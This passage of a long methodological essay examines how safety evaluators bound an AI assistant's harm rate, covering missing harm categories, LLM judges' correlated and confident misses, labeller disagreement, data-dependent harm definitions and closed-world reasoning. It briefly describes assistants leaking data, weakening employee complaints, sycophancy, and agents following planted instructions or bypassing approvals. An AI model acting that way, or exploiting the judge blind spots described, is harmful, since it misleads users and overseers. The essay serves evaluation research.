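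OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model's error rates are far higher on them than in ordinary use. The comparison still shows that a developer can add a missing category later if it has kept the model or the records. The company in the running example could likewise re-read its stored tasks, if they contain the evidence.

The zero-failure formula accounts for harms that a sample misses by chance, but not for harms that have no category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.03% of messages indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 3,000 messages would have a 41% chance of containing none. If there were a category for such messages and the sample contained none, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.1%, which is above the true rate.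 Without the category, none of these messages would be counted, so the formula would give the same 0.1% however common they were.

The list of tested harms has kept growing. OpenAI confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that mental health and emotional reliance had been added to its baseline safety tests before release. It published dedicated tests of behaviour towards users under 18 for the first time with an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models. A bound computed before either change would have covered fewer harms than one computed after it, even if both had the same title and the same value.

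Agents make this harder because new tools bring new ways to fail. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory argue in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) that specific risks change too quickly for any fixed list of labels to cover them. Their system, a family of small models that check an agent's full sequence of actions, classifies each unsafe case by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. These three headings stay the same, but the labels under them vary with the kind of agent. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across many applications and remembers earlier sessions, the researchers added labels for contaminated memory and bypassed approvals. For the coding agent Codex, they added labels for malicious instructions planted in a project's files and destructive changes to the user's workspace.

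The laboratory's rule is to create a new label when none fits, since the closest existing one may be misleading. A misleading label matters less for an overall bound, because each case in the laboratory's benchmark is also labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe case in the wrong subcategory still counts towards the total. The total is too low when a labeller finds no suitable category for an unsafe case and concludes that it is safe.

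A gap in the list can hide a harm in a second way, because *AgentDoG 1.5* uses its categories to generate test cases as well as to label them. The chosen categories determine where the developers insert a risk and how the agent should fail, so a risk missing from the list is likely to be missing from the test cases too. A specialist could still have found the company's weakened complaints in its files, but a test set generated from the 12 categories might contain no example of the harm.

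Most published safety tests cover only risks defined in advance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risk and how well they understood it. It classed 170 of them (81%) as tests of "known knowns", which are predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 searched for new examples of a risk that people had anticipated but did not fully understand. Five dealt with "unknown knowns", which are problems well documented in one field that safety testers tend to overlook. Only two addressed "unknown unknowns", or entirely unforeseen behaviour.

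One of those two used language models to write many new tests, and the other let several models interact and watched for unexpected group behaviour. Both methods can find a harm that nobody had listed, and someone can then write a category for it. But neither method gives the probability of the harms it misses.

GPT-4o's sycophancy is closest to an "unknown known", because researchers were familiar with it but the release tests didn't cover it. This suggests that developers could close some gaps with little effort by comparing their test categories with their own policies and research. It would also help if test developers stated what their tests leave out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) did so explicitly. Such a statement doesn't change the bound, but it helps readers see where the bound doesn't apply.

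### Correcting a judge's errors

When a suitable category exists, the remaining risk is that somebody applies it wrongly. Evaluators increasingly leave this work to a judge, a language model that labels the outputs of other models. Two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. If p is the true rate of harm, the judge flags a fraction TPR · p of all cases correctly and FPR · (1 − p) wrongly. Adding these gives the overall flag rate:

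FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit α. They replace α with the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

Suppose the company wants to show that harm occurs in less than 1% of tasks, and its judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Then α′ is 5% + 85% × 1%, or 5.85%. A flag rate of 5.4% is well above 1%, but it corresponds to a true rate of only about 0.5%. The correction can also go the other way. If a judge catches half of all harm and has no false positives, α′ is only 0.5%. If that judge flags 0.7% of tasks, the true rate is 1.4%, so the company has missed its target even though the flag rate is below 1%.

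The company has to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from tasks that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the cutoff by a margin that depends on the size of both samples. With fewer human labels, a model needs a lower flag rate to pass. At the usual setting, a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit then has at most about a 5% chance of passing, with an approximation error that shrinks as the samples grow.

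For rare harms, this margin can cancel the advantage of using a judge. Suppose people label 2,000 tasks and find ten harmful ones. The judge flags nine of those ten, along with about 5% of the harmless tasks. The company then uses the judge on 10,000 more tasks. Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the cutoff from 5.85% to about 4.95%, which is slightly less than the judge's false alarms alone would produce. An assistant with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about one time in five. The company would have done better without the judge, because the 2,000 human labels alone support an upper bound of about 0.85% with 95% confidence, which is below the 1% limit.

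Almost all of the margin in this example comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, which has a large effect because harmless tasks vastly outnumber harmful ones. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which a judge helps, and a good judge often helps in their experiments. But their simulated tests use a limit of 25%, far above the rates that safety claims usually concern. They also warn that their normal approximation may be less accurate when failures are rare.

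The correction takes the human labels as the truth, so it counts as harm exactly what the labellers marked as harm. Feng and colleagues note that the certificate is relative to the human-labelled data and inherits any bias in it, and they warn against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness. They add that subjective tasks such as safety remain difficult because people disagree about the labels.

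### Errors that judges share

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to check one judge against several others. This would work well if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by asking ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, to choose the better of two answers. They compared the choices with trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

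n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this formula, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using more accurate judges did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. If every further judge had the same correlation with the rest, the formula's result could never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8, however many judges the company added.

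This number describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. But it does mean that agreement among judges is weaker evidence than a simple count suggests. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share, so the evaluator still needs human labels.

Researchers have also found shared errors between language models and "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed answer instead of text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch report that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial decision model called Jev. They suggest possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but their data cannot show which of these are responsible.

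*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev as a judge of safety. Given a response, Jev returns the probability that it is harmful. If that probability is between 7% and 93%, a second judge can decide instead. Outside this range, Jev's verdict is final. A harmful response that Jev passes with high confidence is a "confident miss", and the second judge never sees it.

They began with responses that people had already labelled. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. Two other safety classifiers, set to hand over the same share of cases, missed 15 and 16 of those 30. Independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful responses in the same data. An evaluator with these human labels can estimate the miss rate and allow for it, as Feng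 and colleagues do.

Next, Lee and colleagues used Jev's scores as the reward for training a language model to respond safely. Two annotators then labelled 200 responses, not chosen by simple random sampling, from the last stage of two training runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these that another safety model, Qwen3Guard, had flagged. These were included because they were the most likely to contain harms that Jev had missed. Of the rest, both models had passed 98, Jev had low confidence on 40, and Jev had confidently flagged two.

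Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. The second judge, GPT-4o mini, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Qwen3Guard rated two as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol did catch eight of the nine harmful responses on which Jev was unsure, so it was not a poor judge in general. Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how much judges' errors overlap, but the result does not support the idea that a stronger model will catch what a cheap one misses.

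### When human labellers disagree

The ten misses are less clear-cut than they sound, because the two annotators did not both choose "harmful" for any of them. On the 29 responses where the annotators disagreed, the final label followed one annotator whom the researchers had designated beforehand. Among the 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, eight (13.3%) were labelled "harmful" under this rule, but 20 (33.3%) would have been if one annotator's vote had been enough. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges' shared misses seem to lie on a boundary that people also find unclear. Some of the supposed errors may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague rule.

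The annotators could also answer "cannot judge". The analysis dropped these answers and kept 393 of the 400 labels, using the other annotator's label where the designated annotator could not judge a response. Seven missing labels hardly matter in an audit of this kind, but they are 1.75% of the total, more than 17 times the company's limit of 0.1%. In a bound, the treatment of doubtful cases, for instance whether they count as harm, might therefore determine the result.

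Percentages of agreement can hide such problems. If two labellers each mark 98% of cases as safe at random, they will agree on about 96% of all cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this effect in safety judging, where a dominant "safe" label produces high agreement without much reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators in Lee and colleagues' audit had a kappa of 0.21. Experts also disagree. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's responses in serious mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

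Writing a separate rule for each task can improve agreement between labellers. Li, Luu and colleagues did this for the 110 office tasks in BARC-Bench, basing each rubric on the user's goal, a safe way to reach it and the action that would cause harm. In the meeting example, the labeller decides whether the agent revealed the employee's performance problems in the shared calendar, which is much easier than deciding whether the agent did anything harmful.

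The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. To check it, Li and colleagues had three people review 300 complete runs, made up of five attempts by each of two models at 30 tasks. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average. The judge agreed with the majority in 90.0% of cases and with the unanimous human view in 88.3%. This is good agreement for questions that depend on context and office etiquette. However, the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts along with the runs, which may have biased their answers towards the judge's, and the percentages are not corrected for agreement by chance.

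The benchmark still found many violations. The safest of four models, GPT-6 Astra, committed none in any of its five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, and the least safe, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so on 9.1%. But these figures count only the actions that the rubrics name, and the precise wording that helps labellers agree also leaves more harms out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a task often contains a single hazard, and that the rubrics reflect the norms of reviewers who were mostly researchers and engineers in the United States. If an agent kept the calendar entry discreet but cancelled another team's booking to free the room, a rubric about confidentiality would not count the cancellation.

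### What a second labeller can find

Suppose 1% of the company's tasks leak private data, one of its 12 categories, and its reviewers miss one leak in five. Among 3,000 tasks, they would mark about 24 of the 30 leaks and report a rate of 0.8%. If a more careful labeller then checked a random 1,000 of these tasks, they would find about ten leaks, including two that the reviewers had missed. The company could estimate that its reviewers catch 80% of leaks and correct the rate to 1%, with a wide margin of error because the estimate rests on only ten leaks. Double-checking more tasks would narrow the margin.

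In world B, where 2% of tasks produce a weakened complaint that no category covers, the same check finds nothing. The careful labeller uses the same list as the reviewers, so they agree completely, as they would in the harmless world A. Their agreement is evidence that they apply the list in the same way, but it would be just as high if the list omitted the most common harm in the files.

The correction can erase a sign of the missing category. Suppose the company tries out a model judge that flags every weakened complaint and nothing else. All of these flags are false alarms according to the human labels, so the judge's FPR and its flag rate are both 2%. Solving the flag-rate formula for p gives (2% − 2%) / (TPR − 2%), which is zero for any TPR above 2%. The arithmetic is right given the labels, and the company would discover the harm only if somebody read the 60 flagged letters and was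 free to decide that the mistake was in the list of categories.

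## Whether the harm event must be fixed before the data are seen

If someone reads the 60 flagged letters and adds a category for weakened complaints, the company changes its definition of harm after seeing the data. The zero-failure formula assumes that the definition came first. The company can still validly revise its original 12 categories, but it then needs to use extra data or accept a higher limit.

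### A definition drawn around the sample

Suppose the assistant sends a file to the wrong colleague in 0.2% of tasks, and reviewers find six such cases among the 3,000 tasks. A manager then proposes defining harm as any misdirected file except those six. Under this definition the sample contains no harm, so the formula gives a limit of 0.1%, but the rate of harm in new tasks is still 0.2%.

The formula is valid if the event was chosen without looking at the tasks. The manager looked at the tasks and chose an event that occurred in none of them, so the sample was certain to be clean whatever p was, and is no evidence that p is low.

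Nobody would accept the manager's definition, but a more reasonable one can cause the same problem. The manager could argue that a file sent to a colleague never left the company and so was not a leak. The limit is valid if the company would have adopted this definition regardless of the data, but not if it tried many definitions and kept one that left no hits. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate definitions, each with a true rate of 0.2%, and hits under one are independent of hits under the others. Any single definition has a 0.25% chance of producing no hits in the sample, but the chance that at least one of them produces none is about 92%. The company would then report a limit of 0.1% for a harm whose true rate is 0.2%.

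Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call a similar effect a winner's curse. They consider a vendor who claims that a classifier can meet an accuracy standard under at least one rule from a fixed menu, where each rule determines which inputs the classifier answers. The rule that looks best on a sample tends to look better than it is. An auditor who wants to refute the claim has to show that every rule on the menu fails, and the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the menu's complexity.

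### Testing on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to choose the definition using one part of the data and test it on another. Staff could read 1,500 of the tasks and write any definition they like. Reviewers would then apply it to the other 1,500. If they found no matches, the limit would be 0.2%, twice the original figure, however many definitions the staff had considered.

In world B, where 2% of tasks produce a weakened complaint, the staff could expect to see about 30 weakened complaints in the first half. If they noticed the problem and wrote a category for it, the reviewers would find about 30 more in the second half, and the upper limit would be about 2.7%. This limit is valid even though the harm was missing from the original list.

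The split need not be even. Reading 300 tasks would leave 2,700 for the test and raise the limit for a clean result only from 0.10% to 0.11%. Those 300 tasks would probably contain about six weakened complaints, but a harm that occurs in one task in a thousand would have a 74% chance of not appearing among them.

The second half stays fresh only while its results have no influence on the definition. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study what happens when analysts repeatedly use the same held-out data, as entrants in machine-learning competitions do. They argue that if everything the analysts have learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, they can have arrived at no more than 2^k different definitions, so the probability of a mistake grows by a factor of at most 2^k. If the company received ten yes-or-no answers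 about the second half, it could therefore use the limit for a list of 1,024 definitions, which is 0.66% with 1,500 clean tasks. But staff who read the second half themselves learn far more than ten bits, which makes the guarantee useless.

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the average on the held-out data is close to the average on the analyst's own data, the analyst learns only that the two agree. If not, the analyst gets the held-out average with random noise added. The analyst can ask a huge number of questions, provided that few of them reveal a disagreement. But the algorithm's margin of error, like Hoeffding's, shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is too coarse for harms with a rate near 0.1%.

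### Choosing from a list

The company can also use all 3,000 tasks for the test if it writes down its candidate definitions beforehand. Let there be K of them. A definition with a true rate above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)^n of a clean sample. The probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, K(1 − ε)^n. This step is called the union bound, and it does not require the definitions to be independent. Setting the sum equal to δ gives the limit

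1 − (δ/K)^(1/n).

For 1,000 definitions and 3,000 tasks, the limit is 0.33%, compared with 0.1% for a single definition. With 95% confidence, every definition on the list that has no hits has a true rate below 0.33%, so the company can pick any of these after seeing the results. The limit rises slowly, with the logarithm of K, so a million definitions would give a limit of 0.56%.

The company needs this higher limit only if some of the definitions have hits. If none of the 1,000 does, the sample also has no hits for the single event "harmful under at least one definition on the list", which was fixed beforehand. The ordinary limit of 0.1% applies to that event, and therefore to every definition on the list.

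Conformal risk control has a similar option. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control a family of losses, even an infinite one, by using the most cautious setting that any of them requires. That guarantee holds for each loss separately, so it does not cover a loss that someone chooses after looking at the sample. Their stricter version does, because it scores each task by the worst loss that any member of the family assigns to it. They propose it for small changes to a model's input, but the same mathematics applies to a family of harm definitions. If the family is broad, nearly every task will count as harmful under some definition, and the system will have to hand almost everything to a human.

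Researchers regularly use the union bound to choose system settings. *Learn then Test* (2021) tests each candidate setting as a hypothesis, and under its simplest correction a setting passes only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses this approach to filter false claims out of a model's descriptions of images. It has 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 possible thresholds. Allowing for all the thresholds raises the certified rate of false claims from 10% to 17%.

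Atabuzzaman and colleagues take their thresholds from the scores of the calibration claims, so strictly speaking the list of thresholds is not fixed before the data are seen. The problem is small here because each threshold comes from a single prompt, and the other 399 prompts still provide an independent test of it. A fixed grid of thresholds would have avoided the problem.

Nobody has to write the list out, either. There are about 7 × 10^73 texts of up to 50 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols, including "makes a complaint weaker than the employee wanted". These texts form a finite list of definitions if the company fixes a judge beforehand, such as a language model with fixed settings, to decide whether a given text applies to a given record. For any definition that applies to none of 3,000 sampled records, the limit is 5.6%. That limit is weak, but it covers definitions that nobody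 had thought of when the company collected the data.

### Infinite classes of definitions

Many useful definitions contain adjustable numbers. For example, harm might mean a payment above some amount, and there are infinitely many amounts to choose from. The union bound is useless here because K is infinite. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis found that a bound can instead depend on how many different ways a class of definitions can label a finite set of records.

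A class of harm definitions shatters a set of records if, for every subset, some definition in the class marks exactly that subset as harmful. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. "Payment above t" has dimension 1 because it can mark any single payment or leave it unmarked, but it can't mark the smaller of two payments without also marking the larger. "Payment between s and t" has dimension 2 because no single range can contain the outer two of three payments without the middle one. A rule that allows up to five separate ranges has dimension 10. So does a rule that marks a task if a weighted sum of nine measurements exceeds a threshold, where the weights and threshold are adjustable.

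A standard bound for clean samples comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. Their theorem is about learning an unknown rule from examples. To apply it here, take the unknown rule to be "nothing is harmful". The error of a harm definition is then just its rate of harm, and a definition agrees with the sample if it has no hits. The probability that some definition in the class has a rate above ε and yet no hits in n tasks is at most

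2 · Π(2n) · 2^(−εn/2),

where Π(2n) is the largest number of different ways in which the class can label 2n records.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n tasks. If a definition has a rate above ε, the second sample contains at least εn/2 hits more than half the time (when n is too small for this, the final bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true). So the probability of a misleading first sample is at most twice the probability that some definition has no hits in the first sample and at least εn/2 in the second. The proof then shuffles all 2n records. The chance that all those hits land in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2), as if each hit were a coin toss. The class has at most Π(2n) different labellings of the 2n records, so the union bound works again, with Π(2n) in place of K.

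For a class of dimension d, Π(2n) is at most (2en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. This bound grows far more slowly than 2^(2n), the number of all possible labellings. With d = 10, n = 3,000 and 95% confidence, the limit is 7.5%. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989) lowered the limit to 4.3% with a refined argument in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*.

Both limits are much higher than 0.33%. By Shawe-Taylor and colleagues' formula, the company would need about 183,000 clean tasks to bring the limit for a class of dimension 10 down to 0.1%. With that many, it could look at the data as often as it liked and pick any definition in the class that had no hits. Dwork and colleagues likewise point out that once the sample is large enough for every member of such a class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst's choice depends on the data.

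If any tasks match the chosen definition, the company needs a bound on the gap between observed and true rates. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound that holds for all events in a class at once, but for 3,000 tasks and a class of dimension 10 it allows a gap of 46 percentage points. According to *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026), the best possible sample size for a gap of ε is of order d/ε² in the worst case, where d is the dimension. A gap of one percentage point at dimension 10 would therefore take something like 100,000 tasks.

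### Why some restriction is unavoidable

No useful limit on the probability of harm can hold for every possible definition of harm, so a class of definitions has to be chosen. Suppose that no single record has a positive probability, as with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If harm is defined after the sample is drawn as "everything not in the sample", no sampled record counts as harm. But the sample is a finite set of records that each have probability zero, so the whole set has probability zero and harm has probability 1. The only limit that is valid for every definition is therefore 100%.

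The occasional repeats in real records make little difference. If no record has a probability above one in a billion, the 3,000 records in the sample have a combined probability of at most 0.0003%, so everything outside them still has a probability of at least 99.9997%.

The same construction works for any class of infinite VC dimension, even one that leaves out most definitions. Such a class shatters some set of 3 million records. Whatever 3,000 tasks the company draws from that set, the class contains a definition that marks exactly the records missing from the sample. This definition has no hits in the sample, and if all 3 million records are equally likely, its rate is at least 99.9%. Larger shattered sets bring the rate arbitrarily close to 100%. A distribution-free limit for a whole class is therefore possible only if the class has finite VC dimension, which agrees with Blumer and colleagues'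 theorem on which classes are learnable.

A class of harm definitions can look simple and still have infinite VC dimension. If harm means a payment in any of five ranges, the dimension is 10, but it becomes infinite if the number of ranges has no cap.

A similar problem arises when a flexible program learns the definition of harm from the data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the example of a classifier that memorises the label of every training case and predicts 1 for everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training data but is wrong on half of all new cases, which is no better than guessing. If the company trained a harm classifier on its 3,000 tasks until it raised no alarms, then used that zero count to set a limit on harm, the limit would be no better founded than the manager's.

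### Relabelling old records

When people recognise a new kind of harm, they can relabel stored records. Suppose a manager reports that a weakened complaint left unsafe equipment in use, and the company writes a category for such cases. It can then draw 3,000 tasks at random from its archive and have reviewers apply the category. Because the definition came from the manager's report and not from these tasks, they serve as a fresh sample even though they are older than the definition. The ordinary limits apply, with no allowance for a list or class of possible definitions.

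Relabelling can also show how common a harm was before anyone had defined it. Sharma and colleagues applied their definitions of disempowerment to conversations on which Claude users had submitted feedback, going back to the last quarter of 2024. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common over the following year, particularly after May 2025, though the researchers don't know why. The mix of users submitting feedback may have changed over the period, in which case the earlier and later conversations are not comparable samples.

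Relabelling cannot recover facts that the company never stored, such as what a manager did after reading an email. A relabelled archive also describes the assistant as it was when the records were made, and the company may have replaced the assistant's model since then.

The case that led to the discovery must stay out of the test sample because it was not selected at random. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 tasks and somebody reports an instance. If the company adds this case to 3,000 tasks without the harm, the observed rate is one in 3,001, about 33 times the true rate. The case does count towards the rate at which new kinds of harm appear, so Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category needs to include it.

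The limit needs more care if staff found the case while reading the sample itself. If they based the new definition only on that one task, the remaining 2,999 tasks can still test it. But any of the 3,000 tasks might have prompted its own definition, so the company has to allow for 3,000 possible definitions. If no other task meets the new definition, the limit is 0.37%. In practice, people who have read the whole sample will find it hard to forget the rest of it when they set the boundaries of the new category. A separate sample from the archive is safer and, if the records already exist, takes only the reviewers' time.

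### What has to be fixed

The argument about unnamed harms began with the premise that a bound needs a harm event, but the company doesn't have to name that event before it collects data. If it doesn't, it must either fix a class of definitions of limited size or complexity without looking at the sample, or hold back data that it doesn't use to choose the definition. Either way, reviewers or a program must be able to tell from the stored record whether a definition applies.

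Even under the corrected premise, people still have to notice harm. The limit of 5.6% for short texts holds for "makes a complaint weaker than the employee wanted" even if nobody at the company has thought of that definition, but only if the definition has no hits. In world B it has about 60, and the company will not find out until somebody applies the definition to the records.

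## The default of no harm compared with the closed-world assumption

In world B, reviewers enter 0 for every weakened complaint because no category applies to it. They treat the lack of a finding of harm as a finding of no harm. Database researchers formalized this step in the 1970s, and their work shows what must be true for it to be safe.

### From a missing entry to a false statement

An airline's database lists the flights that exist and leaves out the ones that don't. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the rule behind this conclusion the closed-world assumption. Let DB be a database of facts and rules written in logic. An atomic statement applies one predicate to named things, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse". The rule collects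 the negation of every atomic statement that has no proof from DB:

N = { not p : p is atomic and DB does not prove p }.

The answers to a query are then whatever follows from DB and N together. Under the open-world assumption, they are whatever follows from DB alone, and a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from DB stays unknown.

Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The query is "Who does not teach B?" On the open-world reading there are no answers, because the database does not rule out that c and d also teach B. The closed-world reading treats the eight teacher–student pairs with no entry as false, so the answer is c and d.

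Most people expect the closed-world answer, and it saves entering the negative facts, which far outnumber the positive ones in most domains. But Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If a clerk forgot to enter that d teaches B, the answer would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the database.

A program doesn't need to store N. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes a rule that lets it infer "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. Clark justifies the rule by reading the database as if it contained complete definitions. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of a textbook on AI, explains how this works. Suppose the rules for a statement h are

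h if c₁; h if c₂; … ; h if cₙ.

Each rule gives one sufficient condition for h, and no number of sufficient conditions can show that h is false. Clark's completion replaces them with

h if and only if c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ.

Under the closed-world assumption, h is false whenever all n conditions are false, and a statement with no rules is false. In the textbook's example, a program treats a circuit breaker as working unless the user reports that it is broken.

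The company's labelling instructions have the same structure. Each of the 12 categories gives a sufficient condition for harm, such as "a task is harmful if it leaks private data". The instruction to label everything else "no harm" turns "if" into "if and only if" by adding the claim that every harm falls under some category (in the earlier notation, that D lies wholly inside H). The company may never have meant to claim this, but its labels are correct only if the claim is true.

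| Closed-world database | Labelled sample |
|---|---|
| Stored facts and rules | The record of a task and the 12 categories |
| A program searches for a proof of p | A reviewer checks the task against each category |
| Every proof fails, so "not p" | No category applies, so 0 |
| Correct if the database has no gaps about p | Correct if the record shows every harm and some category covers it |

Negation as failure is stricter than most reviewing about unfinished searches. A sound program draws no conclusion if its search for a proof never ends, but a reviewer who runs out of the two minutes allowed for a task will often enter 0.

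Closed-world reasoning can also contradict the database. Suppose DB contains only the statement "Pa or Pb". Neither Pa nor Pb can be proved, so the rule adds "not Pa" and "not Pb", which together contradict that statement. Reiter proves that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, whose rules never conclude "A or B".

Labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company's ledger shows that the assistant paid an invoice twice, and one of two tasks must have made the second payment, but reviewers can't tell which. If they label each task separately, both get 0 because harm can't be established for either, although one of them was certainly harmful. A program could detect the contradiction in a logic database, but the calibration sample records only a 0 for each task, and those two labels are consistent with each other.

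### The qualification problem

The closed-world assumption is tempting partly because no one can finish writing down every exception. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, met this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. For example, to cross a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy observes that a rule listing all such conditions would be almost impossible to apply, and that anyone could still think of another to add. He calls this the qualification problem.

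He proposed writing a short rule with an open-ended exception: a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. A method called circumscription then adds the conjecture that nothing prevents it except things whose existence follows from the known facts. If those facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, the program treats the boat as usable. In general, circumscribing a predicate means assuming that it applies only where the facts require it to. For example, given that A, B and C are blocks, one may conjecture that there are no other blocks.

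McCarthy treats these conclusions as conjectures, which are correct only if the person or program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He also notes that the language must contain the "somethings" that may prevent the use of a boat. Without a general term of this kind, one can't write the rule.

The rule "A task is harmless unless something about it was harmful" has the same form, and a 13th category for "any other harm" provides the general term. If nothing in the record indicates a particular harm, reviewers will conjecture that there was none.

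### Closure by default and closure by vocabulary

The rule that defines N applies only to statements that the database's language can express. "Teacher c teaches B" is such a statement, and the closed-world assumption makes it false by default because it has no proof. Closure by vocabulary, unlike this closure by default, occurs when the language lacks a predicate that a statement needs. If teacher c bullies B but the language has no predicate for bullying, neither "c bullies B" nor its negation appears in DB or N, and nobody can enter the fact or ask about it.

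An open-world reading removes only the first kind of closure. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a system that checks plans for robots, and calls the open-world assumption "non-negotiable" when a safety-critical system has incomplete perceptual data. This is sensible, since a camera's failure to detect a child behind a sofa does not show that the space is empty. However, the robot must eventually either act or not act, and a checker that approves every plan it cannot prove unsafe would restore the default of no harm at that step. Under either reading, a hazard for which the checker's language has no concept can't make a plan count as unsafe.

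A middle course is to apply the closed-world assumption only where the record is known to be complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) set out this rule in *ClosureBench*. Let C be the set of predicates that somebody has declared complete. If a statement with predicate P has no proof and no explicit denial, it is false when P is in C and unknown otherwise. For example, suppose a log shows that a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention approval to deploy it. If the log contains every approval, the software has none; otherwise, nobody can tell from the log.

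Belardinelli and colleagues gave six language models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta short cases of this kind and told them which rule to apply. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to almost 100%. But in the scenarios where the right answer depends on the rule, the share that a model got right under all three rules ranged from 18% to 99%. Many of the errors were cautious ones, in which a model answered "unknown" although the prompt declared the record complete. The opposite error is worse for a judge of harm, because it turns a gap in the record into "no harm". Four of the models never made that error when the rule was to treat the record as complete for only some predicates. The other two correctly answered only 31% and 52% of the cases with an incomplete predicate. So an evaluator who uses a model as a judge should check how it handles missing facts, even if its overall accuracy is high.

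The company could use the same rule. All payments go through its ledger, so if the ledger shows no unauthorised payment, a reviewer can safely enter 0 for that category. The log does not record what happens after an email is sent, so for harms that occur then, the reviewer should enter "unknown" if the scheme allows a third label. But because C is a subset of V, the company can declare its record complete or incomplete only for harms it has a term for, and it has no term for weakened complaints.

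A vocabulary can lack names as well as predicates. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter separates the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. By checking everyone on the company's staff list, reviewers can show that no task harmed an employee. To conclude that no task harmed anybody, they must also assume domain closure, which is false if the assistant has been giving outside contractors the wrong safety instructions.

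A labelling scheme can record a harm as 0 either because the evidence is missing or because the scheme has no category for it, and both can happen in the same sample. Suppose the assistant emails salary data to an outsider, and the log omits the recipient's address. The scheme has a category for leaks, but the reviewer sees no evidence of one and enters 0 by default. In the next task, the assistant weakens a complaint, and the reviewer enters 0 because the scheme has no category for that harm. The two zeros look the same in the calibration sample, but the company would have to fix its logs to catch the first harm and add a category to catch the second.

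### How each conclusion responds to new information

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Closed-world reasoning and circumscription are non-monotonic, so a new premise can remove one. Adding "d teaches B" to the school's database removes d from the answer to "who does not teach B?". Adding "D is a block" means one can no longer infer by circumscription that A, B and C are the only blocks.

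The label on a single task works this way. If the company adds a category for weakened complaints and applies it to the record of task 17, the label changes from "no harm" to "harm".

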